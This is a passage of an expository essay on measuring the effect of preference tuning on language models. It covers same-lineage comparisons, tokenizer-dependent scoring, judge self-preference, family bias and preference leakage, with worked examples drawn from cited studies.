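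With many models, researchers can adjust for differences between them, but they should adjust only for what was fixed before tuning. Greenland and Robins describe studies of diet and heart disease that adjusted for blood pressure and cholesterol measured afterwards. Diet affects both, so the adjustment removed part of diet's effect. Answer length can cause the same problem on a preference benchmark. If tuning makes answers longer and voters like longer answers, correcting for length removes part of tuning's effect. A researcher may want this, but the result no longer measures the full effect of tuning.

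Sampling noise is a separate problem, and more data does solve it. Suppose each score is the percentage of prompts on which a model beats a fixed opponent, and each model gets its own 1,000 prompts. The gap of −3 between tuned P and untuned Q then has a 95% margin of about 4.3 points, so it could be due to chance. With 100,000 prompts each, the margin falls to about 0.4. The extra prompts measure the −3 gap more precisely, but they don't bring it any closer to the effect of tuning, which is still +15. The margins that Arena publishes with its ratings also reflect noise in the votes, so a narrow margin doesn't show why a model is ahead.

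### Rankings that depend on the data

The size of the gap between two models also depends on what the benchmark contains, as the appendix to *STRABLE* (2026) shows mathematically. The paper studies tabular learning, which means predicting one column of a table from the others, such as a salary from a job title and a country. The same mathematics applies to any benchmark that averages scores over several datasets, including benchmarks for chatbots.

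The appendix begins with a simple account in which a model's score on a dataset is its long-run average plus random noise. It then adds a term for inductive bias:

$$X_{i,d} = \mu_i + \beta_i^{\top} z_d + \varepsilon_{i,d}$$

X is the score of model i on dataset d, and μ is the model's average score over all the datasets the benchmark might have included. The vector z lists features of the dataset, such as the length of its text entries. The vector β gives how much each feature raises or lowers this model's score, and ε is noise with variance σ². Inductive bias here means a tendency to do well on some kinds of data and badly on others. This tendency results from bias in Mitchell's sense, because a learner does well where the generalisations it prefers are right.

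Now average the scores of two models, i and j, over N datasets. The gap between the averages varies around its true value Δ with variance ν²/N, where

$$\nu^2 = \mathrm{Var}_d\big[(\beta_i-\beta_j)^{\top} z_d\big] + 2\sigma^2$$

and the first term measures how much the features make the gap vary from one dataset to another. If the two models respond to every feature in the same way, this term is zero and only noise is left. The more differently they respond, the more the gap depends on which datasets are in the benchmark. The probability that the benchmark ranks the worse model first is Φ(−Δ√N/ν), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. A large lead is therefore not enough for a reliable ranking. It has to be large compared with ν.

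In the appendix's example, the best model leads a stronger rival by 0.05 and a weaker one by 0.20. The stronger rival's biases are similar to the best model's, but the weaker rival's are very different, which makes its ν five times as large. If the stronger rival's ν is 1, dividing each lead by its ν gives 0.05 and 0.04. The weaker rival is therefore harder to beat reliably, and being equally sure of the result would take about 56% more datasets.

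*STRABLE*'s own results show how much this can matter. The benchmark has 108 tables, and the researchers ran 445 pipelines, most of which combine a method for turning text into numbers with a method for making predictions. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Rankings from two random halves of the benchmark had a τ of about 0.86, which means that about 7% of pairs of pipelines changed order. The researchers then compared the ranking on the third of the tables with the fewest words per cell to the ranking on the third with the most. Here τ was about 0.09, so roughly 45% of pairs changed order. A τ this close to zero means the two rankings are almost unrelated, not reversed, although the researchers describe the ranking as almost entirely overturned.

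Other ways of dividing the tables mattered much less. In six of the eight application fields, including health and energy, the ranking matched the full ranking about as closely as one from a random subset of the same size would. So a ranking can stay about the same when the subject changes, yet shift when the tables differ in a feature that the models handle differently.

The top-ranked model on a language benchmark can also depend on which tasks are included. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) re-ranked 55 models on every four-task subset of SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Across the 70 subsets, six different models came first. All 55 models were strong, so some of these changes at the top may reflect small differences and noise.

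The mix of prompts can also change which model leads. Suppose the tuned P scores 75 on writing prompts and 35 on coding prompts, while the tuned Q scores 50 and 70. With equal numbers of each, P again scores 55 and Q 60. If 70% of the prompts are about writing, P leads by 63 to 56. The two models tie when writing makes up about 58% of the prompts. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would make the ranking more certain, but it would not explain why one model leads.

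The formula suggests a second advantage of comparing a tuned model with its own base model. The two probably respond to most features similarly, so the gap between their scores should vary less across datasets than a gap of the same size between unrelated models. *STRABLE* doesn't test this, and tuning could change how a model responds to features.

### Holding the base model fixed

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a common confounder in data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. This leaderboard recorded accuracy on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, maths and following instructions, so it is not a preference benchmark. It is useful here because many people submitted models they had tuned from the same few base models.

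The researchers first had to find out which base model each entry came from. The leaderboard's column for this often names an already fine-tuned model, so they used model names, architectures and parameter counts instead, and identified the base of 3,360 of the 4,576 models. They report that the dataset for their causal analysis contains more than 1,500 models.

They then looked for patterns in the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most. Three directions accounted for about 97% of the variation across the whole leaderboard, but the directions differed between some groups of models when the analysis was repeated separately for each of the eight most common base models. Models built on five of them (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) varied in nearly the same directions, with distances of 0.03 or less, where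 0 means identical. Models built on Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were between 0.23 and 0.36 away from those five. Brand was a poor guide to similarity, as the Qwen2.5-7B group was 0.02 from the Llama-3-8B group and 0.31 from the Qwen2.5-0.5B group.

Knowing the base model also improved predictions. Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models built on Qwen2.5-14B and tried to predict them. Their errors were clearly smaller when they used only the 332 models with that base than when they used the whole leaderboard.

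The researchers also tested whether improving one skill improves another. A strong base model raises many scores at once, so two skills can rise together across a leaderboard even if training one does nothing for the other. To avoid this, the researchers compared models that share a base. For each base, they split the scores into statistically independent sources of variation. They then searched for a single set of underlying skills that fits every base, letting the strength of the links between skills differ between bases. For four bases, they found a causal chain from general reasoning to following instructions to advanced maths. The link from instructions to maths was about twice as strong for the two Qwen bases as for the two Llama bases.

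The evidence for the chain itself is weaker than the evidence for the differences between bases. Jin and colleagues left out Qwen2-7B because it fitted the pattern less well. When they added two smaller base models, the first skill turned into a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions, which makes its link to the second skill doubtful. They also tested the chain directly by fine-tuning four base models on about 500 instruction-following prompts. The predicted gain on hard maths problems appeared only in the Qwen models. Accuracy rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed at 5% for Llama-3-8B and fell from 13% to 12% for Gemma-2-9B.

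The study's scores before and after instruction tuning include a real counterpart to P and Q:

| | Following instructions, before and after | Hard maths, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% and 53% | 5% and 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% and 61% | 23% and 33% |

On maths, Llama started 18 points behind Qwen and gained six with tuning, so the tuned Llama models still score 12 points below the untuned Qwen model. Treating that gap as the effect of tuning would lead to the false conclusion that tuning damages mathematical ability. On following instructions, the tuned Qwen models lead the tuned Llama models by eight points, although Llama gained 41 points and Qwen 28. The figures after tuning are averages over the instruction-tuned models on the leaderboard, excluding those specialised for maths. They therefore reflect everything the developers did after pretraining, including supervised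 fine-tuning, and not preference tuning alone.

Jin and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating a tuning method name the exact pretrained checkpoint and estimate the method's effect separately for each base model.

### The argument for comparing within a lineage

The case for same-lineage comparison has five premises.

1. The question is what preference tuning did to a particular model. Someone with a different question can reject the argument here.

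2. The answer is the difference between the model's score with tuning and the score it would have had without it. Greenland and Robins add that such a counterfactual makes sense only if the treatment could have been withheld. Preference tuning passes easily, because the developer could have stopped training one stage earlier.

3. Another model can replace the untuned version only if it would get the same score. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for medical researchers, calls this comparing "like-with-like", which means that the groups should differ only in the treatment.

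4. Unrelated models rarely meet this condition, and their scores don't show when they do. Base models vary in their leanings, and the leaderboard data show how far apart their scores can be. Two of them could still tie by luck. But to confirm that P and Q had tied before tuning, a researcher would need P's untuned score, and with that score there is no further need for Q.

5. The checkpoint that preference tuning started from is the untuned version, and researchers can test it directly. Medicine has no equivalent, since nobody can both take a drug and not take it. A developer can save a copy of the weights before tuning and run both versions on the same prompts.

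It follows that the right comparison for the tuned P is with P's own starting checkpoint, which gives 55 − 40 = 15.

The fifth premise is the easiest to get wrong. If researchers compare against the base model instead of the last checkpoint before preference tuning, the difference also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. The conclusion is also narrow, because the 15-point difference applies to P and may not hold for other base models.

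*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) uses this design to study why models give in to hints and to users' stated opinions. The researchers run each assistant and its own base model with the assistant's tokenizer, so the prompts are identical byte for byte and only the weights differ. In four of their five families, the base model had little of the internal pattern that separates giving in from resisting in the assistant. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, the base model was already closer to the assistant. A study that compared one family's assistant with another's base model could not have distinguished such an exception from an effect of training.

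*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) studies the effect of model size only within brands such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, because performance follows different patterns in each. This removes some of the differences between developers, but models within a brand can still vary a lot, as the distance between the small and large Qwen2.5 groups on the leaderboard shows.

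### When the total difference is what matters

The strongest objection is that most people who read a leaderboard don't care what caused the scores. A company choosing a chatbot gets the combined result of pretraining, tuning and any luck in either. If customers prefer Q's answers, Q is the better purchase, and the company doesn't need to know which of these factors made the difference.

Epidemiologists accept the same reasoning for descriptive questions, which ask what is the case rather than what caused it. *Let the question determine the methods* (Conroy and Murray, 2020) discusses a study of whether people diagnosed with frozen shoulder are also diagnosed with cancer. Critics on Twitter complained that the study did not control for confounding. Conroy and Murray reply that for descriptive goals such control is often unnecessary and can do harm. A doctor deciding which patients to check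 for cancer needs to know how often the two conditions occur together, whatever the reason. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, quotes the epidemiologist Hernán as saying "There is no such thing as a 'spurious association'" unless someone interprets it causally.

Adjustment could harm the company choosing a chatbot. Removing the 18-point head start that Q got from pretraining would put P ahead by 13 points. The company would then buy the model its customers like less because of an improvement they will never notice.

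The objection is therefore right about product choice, where comparing unrelated models is the correct method. It does not refute the argument for same-lineage pairs, because it addresses a different question from the one in the first premise. It is a mistake to use evidence about one question to answer the other, for example by citing Q's five-point lead as proof that its developer is better at preference tuning.

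A descriptive comparison can still need a different kind of correction. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* notes that researchers may have to adjust when their sample differs from the population they want to describe, as when they standardise death rates by age. Similarly, a benchmark's mix of prompts can differ from the mix a chatbot will receive in use. A company whose staff mostly use the chatbot for writing should give the writing prompts more weight. If writing makes up 70% of its prompts, it should choose P, even though Q leads on the evenly split benchmark.

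A company deciding whether to pay for preference tuning on its own base model needs to know what effect the tuning would have on that model, which it can't learn from the scores of 55 and 60. P's gain of 15 and Q's gain of 2 are more useful, but they differ so much that the company would still have to test the tuning on its own model.

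## Judges and scoring rules that favour one family

The example of P and Q assumed that the benchmark measures every model fairly. If it favours one family's answers, a gap can appear between two models that people like equally. That gap is a measurement error, unlike Q's advantage from pretraining, which is real because people do prefer Q's answers. The error misleads a company choosing a chatbot as well as a researcher studying tuning.

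The error can come from the formula that turns a model's probabilities into a score, or from the preferences of the judge or reward model that scores the answers.

### Tokenizers and answer length

Benchmarks made of labelled answer pairs often use a model's own probabilities to decide which answer it favours. The log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a sum over the answer's n tokens:

$$\ell(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

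Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so an extra token can lower the sum but never raise it. Comparing sums therefore often favours the shorter answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes this problem and the usual remedies. One is to divide the sum by the answer's length in tokens, characters or bytes. Another is to subtract the log-probability that the model gives the same answer without the question, so that the score measures how much more likely the question makes the answer.

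Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens makes the score depend on the tokenizer, which differs between families. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) points out that two models could give every string the same probability and still get different scores. Suppose a question describes chest pain, the preferred answer is "Call a doctor" and the rejected one is "Wait until tomorrow". Both models give these answers log-probabilities of −6.0 and −7.5, respectively. The first model's tokenizer keeps every word whole, so the preferred answer scores −2.0 per token and the rejected one −2.5. The second model's tokenizer splits "until" and "tomorrow" into two tokens each, which raises the rejected answer's score to −1.5, above the preferred answer's −2.0.

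| Scoring rule | "Call a doctor" | "Wait until tomorrow" | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, both models | −6.0 | −7.5 | Call a doctor |
| Per token, first model (3 and 3 tokens) | −2.0 | −2.5 | Call a doctor |
| Per token, second model (3 and 5 tokens) | −2.0 | −1.5 | Wait until tomorrow |
| Per character, both models (13 and 19 characters) | −0.46 | −0.39 | Wait until tomorrow |

With the average per token, the benchmark marks the first model right and the second wrong, although the two would behave identically in use. The sum and the average per character each give both models the same result, but the two rules select different answers as the preferred one, so a rule can be fair between families and still measure preference poorly.

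Uneven splits like these are common. The tokenizer in *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how training examples affect what a model learns, splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" as one. It also splits "himself" but none of the other reflexive pronouns in the test. Li's RewardBench agreement rates use the average per token, so they are safer for comparing a base and a tuned Qwen2.5 model, which can share a tokenizer, than for comparing Qwen with Llama.

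It is less clear how often the tokenizer changes a result. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) compared models with different tokenizers and used undivided sums to keep the scores independent of how each model splits a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the models preferred sentences with fewer tokens. Some showed a significant difference in token counts, but the pattern was not consistent across models. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, recommends a length rule for each task and finds that the recommended rule usually scores close to the best available one. The rule makes no difference on some tasks, such as those where the only answers are "yes" and "no" and each is a single token.

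Several scoring choices together can reverse a ranking. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, ranked six small Norwegian models under two reasonable setups. The models had the same architecture and training procedure and differed only in their pretraining text. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order, and the top model under one setup came last under the other. One setup scored answers by sums and the other by averages per character. The setups also differed in question format, metric, rescaling and how they averaged over tasks, so the reversal can't be attributed to answer length alone.

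A shared tokenizer doesn't settle which scoring rule to use either. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, averaging per character often ranked candidate answers better on two common benchmarks. Averaging per token often did better for models fine-tuned to write an answer's label and scored on those labels. If the best rule changes with training, the measured gain from tuning can depend on the rule, even when the tuned and untuned models share a tokenizer.

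### Judges and their own families

A judge model that rates its own family highly may be rating it accurately. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers, and looked at cases where exactly one of the two models, the judge or its rival, was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem in these cases, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. Measuring a judge's bias therefore requires an independent measure of how good each answer is.

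Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings for this purpose. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models then acted as judges. Three trained annotators also rated every answer on six qualities, including helpfulness and completeness. The researchers, who worked at Amazon Web Services, fitted this regression:

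$$\tilde S_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j\,\mathbf 1[m=j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,\mathbf 1[m\neq j,\ F(m)=F(j)] + \eta_d + \varepsilon_{idmj}$$

The left-hand side is judge j's rating of model m's answer to prompt i on quality d, and S is the average human rating of the same answer. The constant α is common to all ratings, δ accounts for judges that give every model higher ratings, β measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the human ratings, and η accounts for qualities that tend to receive higher ratings. The indicator **1** is one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. γ is the bonus a judge gives its own answers, λ is the bonus it gives other models in its family F, and ε is noise.

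In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so the judge scores an answer that people rate at 0.5 as 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. Without the human ratings, nobody could tell this 0.25 bonus from a real difference in quality.

GPT and Claude judges rated other models in their own families higher than the human ratings justified, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonus for a judge's own answers was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for the two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, which gave its own answers unusually harsh ratings for faithfulness.

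The bonuses were small, but so were the differences between models, since most average ratings fell between 0.9 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-bias. A bonus of that size would hardly matter when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but it could decide whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o ranks higher.

The estimates depend on the quality of the human ratings. The three annotators all agreed 81% of the time, but a measure that corrects for chance agreement averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If noisy ratings miss part of a real difference in quality, the regression counts that part as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis once with ratings from other families' models instead of human ones and once with a correction for answer length, and the main results held. The regression also assumes that judges and people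 otherwise have the same tastes in style. If Claude judges favour a tone that Claude models use and people are indifferent to, the regression will count this as family bias. The preference would still distort the ranking, but its cause would be the tone rather than the family.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another family that learned from the judge's answers. Developers often have a large model write the training data for a smaller one, and the same few large models serve as judges. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this bias its name and distinguishes three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the data: they are the same model, one inherits from the other by being fine-tuned from it or trained on its outputs, or they belong to the same family.

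The researchers started from pretrained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which had no earlier assistant training that could affect the results. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of each small model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the copies' answers on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

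For two copies i and j, taught by the models of the same name, the leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac12\left(\frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i)-\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)}{\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\mathrm{WR}(j,j)-\mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}{\mathrm{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

where WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives copy i, and AVG(i, j) is the average of copy i's win rates under the two judges. The score measures how much better each copy does when its own teacher is the judge. If each copy wins 62% of comparisons under its teacher and 38% under the other judge, the average is 50% and the score is 24%.

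That is close to the 23.6% for Mistral with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges. Qwen's score with the same pair was 27.9%. With Llama and Gemini, the scores for Mistral and Qwen were 16.4% and 21.9%, and with GPT-4o and Llama they were −0.1% and 1.7%. All the large scores involve Gemini. The method detects leakage only when the two judges have different preferences, so the low scores for GPT-4o and Llama may reflect similar preferences rather than an absence of leakage.

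The team varied the relationship and the training method using Mistral with GPT-4o and Gemini:

| What changed | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge and data writer are the same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer inherits from the judge | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, with DPO on its verdicts | 5.2% |
| Same model, with its answers only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

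The two inheritance figures come from reusing the original prompts and from using new ones. Sharing a brand alone produced little leakage, since GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured GPT-4o's student far less than GPT-4o did. Training on the judge's answers through SFT also caused much more leakage than training on its verdicts through DPO. In the DPO experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on answers written by people, so the 5.2% reflects only the verdicts.

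When asked to recognise their student models' answers, the judges did no better than around chance. A small trained classifier could tell the three copies apart 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their source. To find out which traces mattered, the team had another model rewrite the answers. Removing their style roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting had almost the same effect. This is consistent with a judge responding to familiar style without identifying who wrote the answer.

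### Reward models that overrate preference-tuned answers

Some favouritism depends on a model's training method rather than its family. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models to score answers to AlpacaEval's 805 questions and compared the scores with human votes on Arena. Models with higher Arena ratings mostly received higher scores, but some models scored far higher than their ratings would predict, and these had all been preference-tuned. When the reward models scored all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection, many of the top scorers were preference-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the commercial models that lead on Arena.

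The most extreme case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, tuned with a relative of DPO. Its Arena rating of 1216 against 1272 for GPT-4o-mini implies that it would win about 42% of votes between them. The researchers measure the error of a reward model as

$$\mathrm{MD} = \left|\frac{\hat P - P}{\max(P,\,1-P)}\right|$$

where P is the win rate implied by Arena and P̂ is the one implied by the reward model's scores. For a reward model from Skywork this mismatch was 0.639, which puts P̂ at about 79%. The other four reward models had mismatches between 0.162 and 0.554 on the same pair, so the problem is widespread but its size varies a lot.

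Formatting seems to be part of the cause. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the answers Skywork's reward model preferred as in those it rejected. Zhu and colleagues subtracted a constant from the overrated model's scores so that its win rate matched the one on Arena, then retrained the reward model on the corrected preferences. The retrained reward model preferred the answers with fewer emojis.

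Different prompts could explain part of the mismatch. Arena's voters write their own, while the reward models scored a fixed list, and a model could do better on that list than on Arena. But a gap between 42% and 79% is hard to explain by prompts alone, because models rank in nearly the same order overall on both sets.

### Evidence that the biases are smaller

On questions with known right answers, researchers can count how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer over another model's right one. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time on maths problems. But a judge that could not solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, even when the wrong one is not its own.

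Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for self-preference by replacing a judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and keeping the rival's answer the same. They counted any extra preference for the judge's own answer over the replacement as self-preference. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning and the replacements about 43%, so only about 19 points were due to self-preference. On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B favoured its own wrong answers 33% of the time, slightly less often than it favoured the replacements.

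In reruns of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons, the new baseline accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained. On MMLU, it was significant for every size of Qwen2.5 tested and grew with model size, from 3 points for the smallest to 19 for the largest.

This correction applies to self-preference and is less informative about family bias. Roytburg and colleagues chose replacements by whether the answer was wrong, without excluding models from the judge's own family. If a replacement comes from that family, the judge's family bias also makes the judge more likely to prefer it, and the subtraction removes that bias along with the effect of the judge's uncertainty.

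Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested family effects directly in *Feedback Forensics*. Their toolkit measures style by having a judge decide which of two answers shows more of a trait, such as politeness or the use of bold text. It scores each model from −1 to 1 on each trait, relative to GPT-4o. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some of the models tested were also Gemini models, so the researchers repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. They used answers to 500 prompts from three Gemini, four Claude and three GPT models.

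Two judges can disagree for reasons unrelated to family, for example because one sees politeness more readily in any answer. The researchers removed such general disagreement with a difference-in-differences design, in which the GPT models, related to neither judge, serve as the baseline:

$$C_F = \underset{m\in F}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[S_{\text{Gemini}}(m)-S_{\text{Claude}}(m)\big] \;-\; \underset{m\in \text{GPT}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[S_{\text{Gemini}}(m)-S_{\text{Claude}}(m)\big]$$

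Here S is the strength that each judge assigns to model m. For bold and italics, the Gemini judge's figures were on average 0.11 higher than the Claude judge's for the GPT models and 0.14 lower for the Claude models. The contrast for the Claude family is −0.14 − 0.11 = −0.25. After adjusting for the judges' general disagreement, the Claude judge found more bold and italic text in Claude's answers than the Gemini judge did.

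Averaged over 40 traits, the contrasts were only 0.025 for Gemini and 0.016 for Claude, each in the direction of the judge's own family. However, positive and negative contrasts cancel out in these averages. Ignoring the sign, the typical contrast was 0.11 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude, and the largest was 0.54, for giving conclusions without full reasoning. A higher figure on that trait isn't praise, so the average doesn't measure favouritism in the ordinary sense. The two judges' rankings of the ten models are more useful evidence. For the typical trait, these rankings had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.93 when the researchers resampled one judge's own verdicts. Changing the judge's family therefore moved some models but left most of the order intact.

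Neither study tests whether these biases change the overall ranking of models. Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Correct Looks Better*, using five benchmarks with known right answers. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b compare pairs of answers without seeing the answer key, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to its verdicts, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by true accuracy. On four benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of pairs of models were in the wrong order. On the fifth, SimpleQA, the judge could answer only about 5% of the questions, yet only 20% of pairs were in the wrong order.

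They then added terms for the judge's possible biases to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\theta_i - \theta_j + \mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf x\big)$$

In the corrected scores, θ is each model's strength, and x records differences in length and formatting and whether an answer came from the judge's own family. The weights w capture the effect of these features, so the strengths no longer include it. The correction improved the rankings slightly on some benchmarks and barely changed them on the rest. This is surprising, because in about 58% of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose between them on qualities other than correctness.

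One explanation is that some superficial qualities correlate with accuracy. Weak models often repeat themselves instead of stopping after their final answer. Adding such repetition to an answer lowered its chance of winning from 65% to 29% in comparisons that correctness could not decide. The judge's bias against repetition therefore tended to move the better model up the ranking.

Preference benchmarks mostly lack right answers, so this result may not carry over to them. In the leakage experiments, bias was smallest on maths questions and larger on more subjective ones, such as writing. Most judges in *Play Favorites* also had a larger self-bias on open questions than on summaries. Remeli and Hardt kept only models whose accuracy differed by at least one percentage point, which makes a ranking easier to get right. Judge bias is therefore unlikely to overturn a ranking of models that differ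 widely in ability, but it could still change which of two closely matched models from different families ranks higher on subjective questions.

### What cancels within a matched pair

A matched pair consists of a preference-tuned model and the checkpoint it was tuned from. Comparing the two removes a judge's liking for their family, provided that the liking is equally strong for both. Let q(m) be the score people would give model m, and simplify the regression from *Play Favorites* so that a judge's score is

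$$J(m) = a + \beta\,q(m) + \lambda\,\mathbf 1[m \in \text{family P}]$$

For the tuned models of two families, P₁ and Q₁, the difference in the judge's scores is

$$J(P_1)-J(Q_1) = \beta\,\big[q(P_1)-q(Q_1)\big] + \lambda$$

For P₁ and its own starting checkpoint P₀, it is

$$J(P_1)-J(P_0) = \beta\,\big[q(P_1)-q(P_0)\big] + \lambda - \lambda$$

and the λs cancel. The sensitivity β does not. A judge with a β of 0.8 would report a true gain of 15 points as 12.

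The cancellation fails if the developer trained the tuned model on the judge's verdicts or answers, because only P₁ then gets the extra credit. Call this credit τ. It adds τ to both differences, and nothing in the pair removes it. Using the invented scores for P and Q again, with β at 1, λ at 8 and τ at 6:

| | People | Judge with a liking for P | The same judge, with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| P before tuning | 40 | 48 | 48 |
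| P after tuning | 55 | 63 | 69 |
| Q after tuning | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| P's gain from tuning | 15 | 15 | 21 |
| P's lead over Q | −5 | 3 | 9 |

The judge's liking for P reverses the order of the two finished models, but it leaves P's gain from tuning correct. Leakage inflates both.

The effect of leakage also depends on the training stage at which it happened. If the judge wrote the SFT data, both the SFT checkpoint and the model after DPO have learned from its answers, so most of the resulting bias should cancel when a researcher compares these two. It would not cancel in a comparison between the base model and the final one. If the judge supplied the preference data, the bias favours only the model after DPO. The leakage experiments suggest that the bias from preference data is smaller, at 5.2% against 23.6% for SFT data, though they cover only one small model and two judges.

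A GPT model supplied some of the verdicts in Olmo 3's preference data, and the evaluator that Li and colleagues list for AlpacaEval 2 is also a GPT model. If a GPT model judged Olmo 3 on that benchmark, some of the 21.5 points that the 7B Instruct model gained during DPO could come from leakage, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

A judge may also favour one member of a same-lineage pair more than the other. The studies of family bias tested finished assistants, so they don't show whether a judge favours a family's earlier checkpoints to the same degree. If the judge favours a style acquired in preference tuning, the tuned model gets more credit than its parent, even when the judge had no part in the training. *CHARM* contains a likely example. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO's name suggests that it was tuned from Gemma-2-9b-it, and the mismatch between these two was 0.582, almost as large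 as the one with GPT-4o-mini. By definition, a mismatch of that size means that the reward model's win rate was at least 29 percentage points away from the one implied by Arena. A same-lineage comparison scored by this reward model would have greatly exaggerated the benefit of tuning.

A similar problem arises when the tuned model is also the judge. In the regression, its own answers get the bonus γ and its parent's get λ, so the difference between the two models' scores still includes γ − λ.

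If a judge favours a starting checkpoint and its tuned version equally, the bias cancels exactly only on a scale where it adds the same amount to both scores, such as Bradley–Terry strengths. It does not cancel exactly in win rates against a fixed opponent. Suppose the checkpoint is as strong as the opponent and tuning adds 0.6 to its strength. Its win rate rises from 50% to 65%, a gain of 15 points. If the judge's bias adds 1 to the strength of both versions, their win rates become 73% and 83%, and the gain shrinks to 10 points. Having the judge compare the two versions directly avoids this, because the extra 1 cancels before the Bradley–Terry formula turns strengths into a win rate.

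Researchers who suspect leakage can score the same pair with a second judge from a family that had no part in the training. *Feedback Forensics* uses a check based on the same idea. If the gain is 21 under the first judge and 15 under the second, and both judges match human ratings equally closely, the difference of 6 estimates the leakage. The second judge's preferences also have to be independent of the first's, which choosing a different family doesn't guarantee. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage relative to each other, so a researcher who used one to check the other could have missed a bias that they share.

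## Comparing a preference-tuned model with the model it came from

To find out what preference tuning did to a model, researchers should compare it with the checkpoint that tuning started from, using the same prompts and scoring. This recommendation appears more in study designs than in written rules. For example, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, studied AI-written fiction with four checkpoints of one OLMo model. They chose these checkpoints because they share the same architecture, size, tokenizer and pretraining, which leaves post-training (everything after pretraining) as the main difference.

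Comparing a matched pair estimates the effect of one tuning run, with its particular data, algorithm and settings, on one starting checkpoint, as measured by one benchmark. It doesn't measure how well the tuning method works in general or how good the finished model is.

### Why the starting model drops out

In an idealised case, the comparison removes the starting model exactly. The solution to the reward-tuning problem, given earlier, multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by an exponential of the reward. Dividing by the base model's probability undoes this, and taking logarithms gives

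$$\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\, r(x,y) - \log Z_x$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the log ratio equals the reward (times β) up to a constant for each prompt. The constant disappears when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

$$\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2\mid x)} = \beta\,\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]$$

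The right-hand side doesn't depend on the base model, so two developers who tune very different base models with the same reward and the same β will get the same number.

The earlier example of two models choosing between answers A and B shows this. The reward doubled the weight of B in both.

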